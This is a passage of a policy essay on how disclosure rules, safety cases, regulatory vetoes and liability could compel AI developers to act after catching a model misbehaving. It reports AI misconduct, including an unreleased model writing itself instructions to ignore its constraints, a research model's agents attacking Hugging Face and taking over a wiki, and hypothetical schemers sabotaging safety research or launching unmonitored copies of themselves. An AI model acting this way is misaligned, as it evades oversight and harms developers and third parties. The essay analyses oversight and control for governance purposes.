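Disclosure rules are a more modest commitment. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, came with six reports of recent incidents. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) reports that in one, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore its normal constraints. Any employee can flag an incident, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

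OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It has set no fixed timetable for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the company says the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case. The framework therefore has no deadline for the incidents outsiders most need to hear about. An analyst quoted by ABC News called it a step in the right direction, but said the process "remains internal and voluntary".

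Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before they can continue it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star".

Under the OpenAI rules that 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case for a training run and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time. If a newly discovered problem could invalidate the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause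 every affected run.

At OpenAI, the senior leader in charge of a run is also accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and performance reviews take this into account. This gives the leader a career stake in the decision, which a general pledge does not. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and a head of research who uses theirs delays their own department's work.

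The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By 18 November OpenAI had extended its reviews so that a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions.

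In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that safety-case reviews would stop a dangerous model, even if outside auditors carried them out. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so the auditors would have to rely on loose judgements under heavy pressure to let work continue. Companies could then continue as before with the auditors' approval. They would also have a reason to avoid hacking tests and other tasks in which a model might misbehave. Westover would prefer fixed limits, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research.

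With a fixed delay, nobody has to interpret ambiguous evidence while a product launch is waiting. But a model caught attacking another company might still be as dangerous after six months, and a harmless model would have to wait just as long.

Shared standards could reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's leaders have also proposed that every company have to show adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability. Their proposal leaves open who would enforce this and what part governments would play.

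### Giving outsiders a veto

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He wants the law to require this because he thinks voluntary measures will never cover every company. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that, under his proposal, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had outrun its safeguards.

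Independent evaluators would also work inside each company with "employee-like access", in the words of Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Such an evaluator might have seen the alerts at OpenAI in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack and questioned the decision to resume testing. But to stop a problem, the evaluator would need a regulator willing to act on their report.

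An earlier draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Hugging Face attack involved the last two, but the damage was probably far below the threshold. To block the model, a regulator would have had to argue that it was about to cause much greater harm.

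Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. That may not be enough, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed. A law on AI evaluators could copy Gujarat's remedy of random assignment, central payment and back-checks.

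Anthropic agreed to revise its leaked draft of an AI safety bill after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would also have overridden some state laws. By the end of November, Amodei was calling for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

The European Union already has some of these powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release, so it may not cover the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

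Redwood Research recommends at least disclosure, a halt and independent approval before reuse after a catch, which is stricter than any of these schemes. A law based on this minimum would have to define what the developer must stop using. For example, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release but hopes to train future models from the same base model.

The independent reviewers might have to consider the model's interests as well as the public's. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote Redwood's 2024 proposal, later regretted that it had not called the continued use of a known schemer "somewhat morally dubious". He thought a model that schemes against its developer is more likely to be unhappy with its situation. Nobody knows whether models can be unhappy, and scheming could come from a goal that involves no feelings. If the worry is sound, good security would not resolve it, because a perfectly contained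 model could still be badly treated. The same worry would apply to keeping a caught model running for experiments.

### Making companies pay

Liability does not require a new regulator, but somebody has to bring a case. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) notes that it (Hugging Face) formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, and describes this as a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Hugging Face may have recovered its losses privately, but the case still shows that neither a developer nor the public can count on the developer's victims to sue.

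State officials have less reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents about the attack, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, and on 24 August Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer protection laws.

Anyone who sues a developer will probably have to prove negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm however careful it had been. Plaintiffs would have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and there are few settled standards for judging that. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, argues that developing frontier AI is as dangerous as keeping wild animals, which already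 carries strict liability, and should be treated the same way.

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how hard a developer looks for misconduct. In a negligence case, a record showing that the company caught its model misbehaving and kept using it could be the best evidence against the company. Some companies might prefer not to create that record, unless courts treat weak monitoring as negligent in itself. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it knew about the misconduct, so it gains by finding out early.

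Criminal law has no offence that clearly fits harm caused by a company's AI agent, because courts usually convict a company through its employees, and an AI agent is not an employee. Slabe proposes a new offence modelled on a British law that convicts large organisations for failing to prevent fraud committed for their benefit. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company's AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and internal use of the system would count. The company could then escape conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions, a burden it would bear because it holds the evidence.

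A conviction could lead to a period of supervision or an order to withdraw the model. Slabe rejects strict liability for this offence because convicting careful companies along with careless ones would weaken the public condemnation a conviction carries. Under his scheme, each trial would focus on the company's safeguards, although he expects few convictions.

The main limitation of liability is that a foiled attempt may harm nobody. The developer then has no damages to pay and has committed no offence of the kind Slabe proposes, so its motive to act has to come from fear of what the model might do next.

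| Device | Who decides | What triggers action | What happens if the developer does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company | A level of risk that it defines | It can rewrite the pledge |
| OpenAI's reporting framework | OpenAI's senior safety leaders | An employee flags an incident | No outside penalty |
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI's senior leaders, each with a veto | A training run, an unanswered alarm or a flaw in the case | Consequences for the responsible leader's performance review |
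| Anthropic's draft bill | The US government, advised by evaluators | Imminent risk of very large harm | The government can block release or use |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A breach of the rules or a serious risk from a model on the market | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| Civil liability | A court | Harm, and someone willing to sue | Damages |
| Slabe's proposed offence | A criminal court | Harm above a threshold | Conviction, and possibly an order to withdraw the model |

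Most mechanisms that can compel a company to act apply only after harm has occurred or when the risk is very serious. Those that respond to earlier evidence let the company decide whether to act. The EU's powers are a partial exception, but only for models already on the market.

### Do foiled attempts persuade anyone?

Governments could close that gap if a catch convinced them to act before anyone was hurt. Redwood expects that proof of a scheming model would help, but some AI safety researchers doubt it. They point out that aviation regulators often acted only after people had died, even when experts already knew about the danger. In this view, good monitoring could even make things worse, because it would prevent the small accidents that alarm the public and leave only those caused by models clever enough to evade it.

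One example the doubters give is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that unsettled people in 2023, when the underlying model was too weak to do much damage. Proper controls would probably have prevented the episode, and people would then have missed the warning. The doubters also expect a company to carry on after a catch if only its safety team sees the evidence.

Defenders of monitoring reply that visible harm may come too late to be a useful warning. A capable scheming model has little reason to cause obvious damage until it has a good chance of winning. Before then, it would do better to sabotage safety research or plant flaws in the training of its successors, which the public might never notice. In those cases, if the company does not catch the model, nobody will. Defenders also doubt that Sydney did much to bring about a response, and they do not expect people to react very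 differently to news that a model tried to launch an unmonitored copy of itself than to news that it succeeded.

Events in 2026 suggest that moderate harm is not enough to produce a law quickly either. The Hugging Face attack damaged another company and led to subpoenas and demands for records. Two members of Congress had also introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require incident reports and independent audits. But Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation had largely stalled by 30 November, with control of Congress due to change in January. Nobody can compare this response with the response to a foiled attack of the same size.

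The reply is convincing about the most dangerous models, since waiting for them to do visible damage would be reckless. But it depends on the evidence leaving the company, which the doubters reasonably question. According to an analysis cited by Slabe, the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes, agents taking over a German wiki fit neither category neatly. A developer could even more easily leave a foiled attempt unreported.

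### Evidence for punishing people

Since sanctions work on people and not on models, a catch may matter mainly as evidence against the people responsible. In the BF Borgers case, for example, the copied working papers allowed the SEC to ban the firm and its owner.

Stopping a model after one catch limits its chances of succeeding at misconduct, even if no court ever punishes anyone. The catch also gives engineers an example to study. The stopping and the studying both have to start before any trial, because sanctions can take years, as the SEC's ban of BF Borgers did, while the agents at Hugging Face spread within hours.

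Treating every catch as evidence of guilt would also make catches rarer, because staff who expected a prosecution would have good reason to run fewer risky tests and to prefer innocent explanations. A defence of reasonable precautions avoids much of this problem. A company that had monitored its model closely and stopped it promptly could use the catch to show that its safeguards worked, although the catch would count against a company that had ignored it. In OpenAI's case, a court would probably ask why the hacking tests resumed so soon after the early warnings.

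The court would need reliable records to answer that question. OpenAI's guidelines call for keeping records of its agents' actions that nobody can alter, and for giving auditors enough access to check a safety case. These protections for evidence are useful, but OpenAI wrote the guidelines and, for now, can change them.
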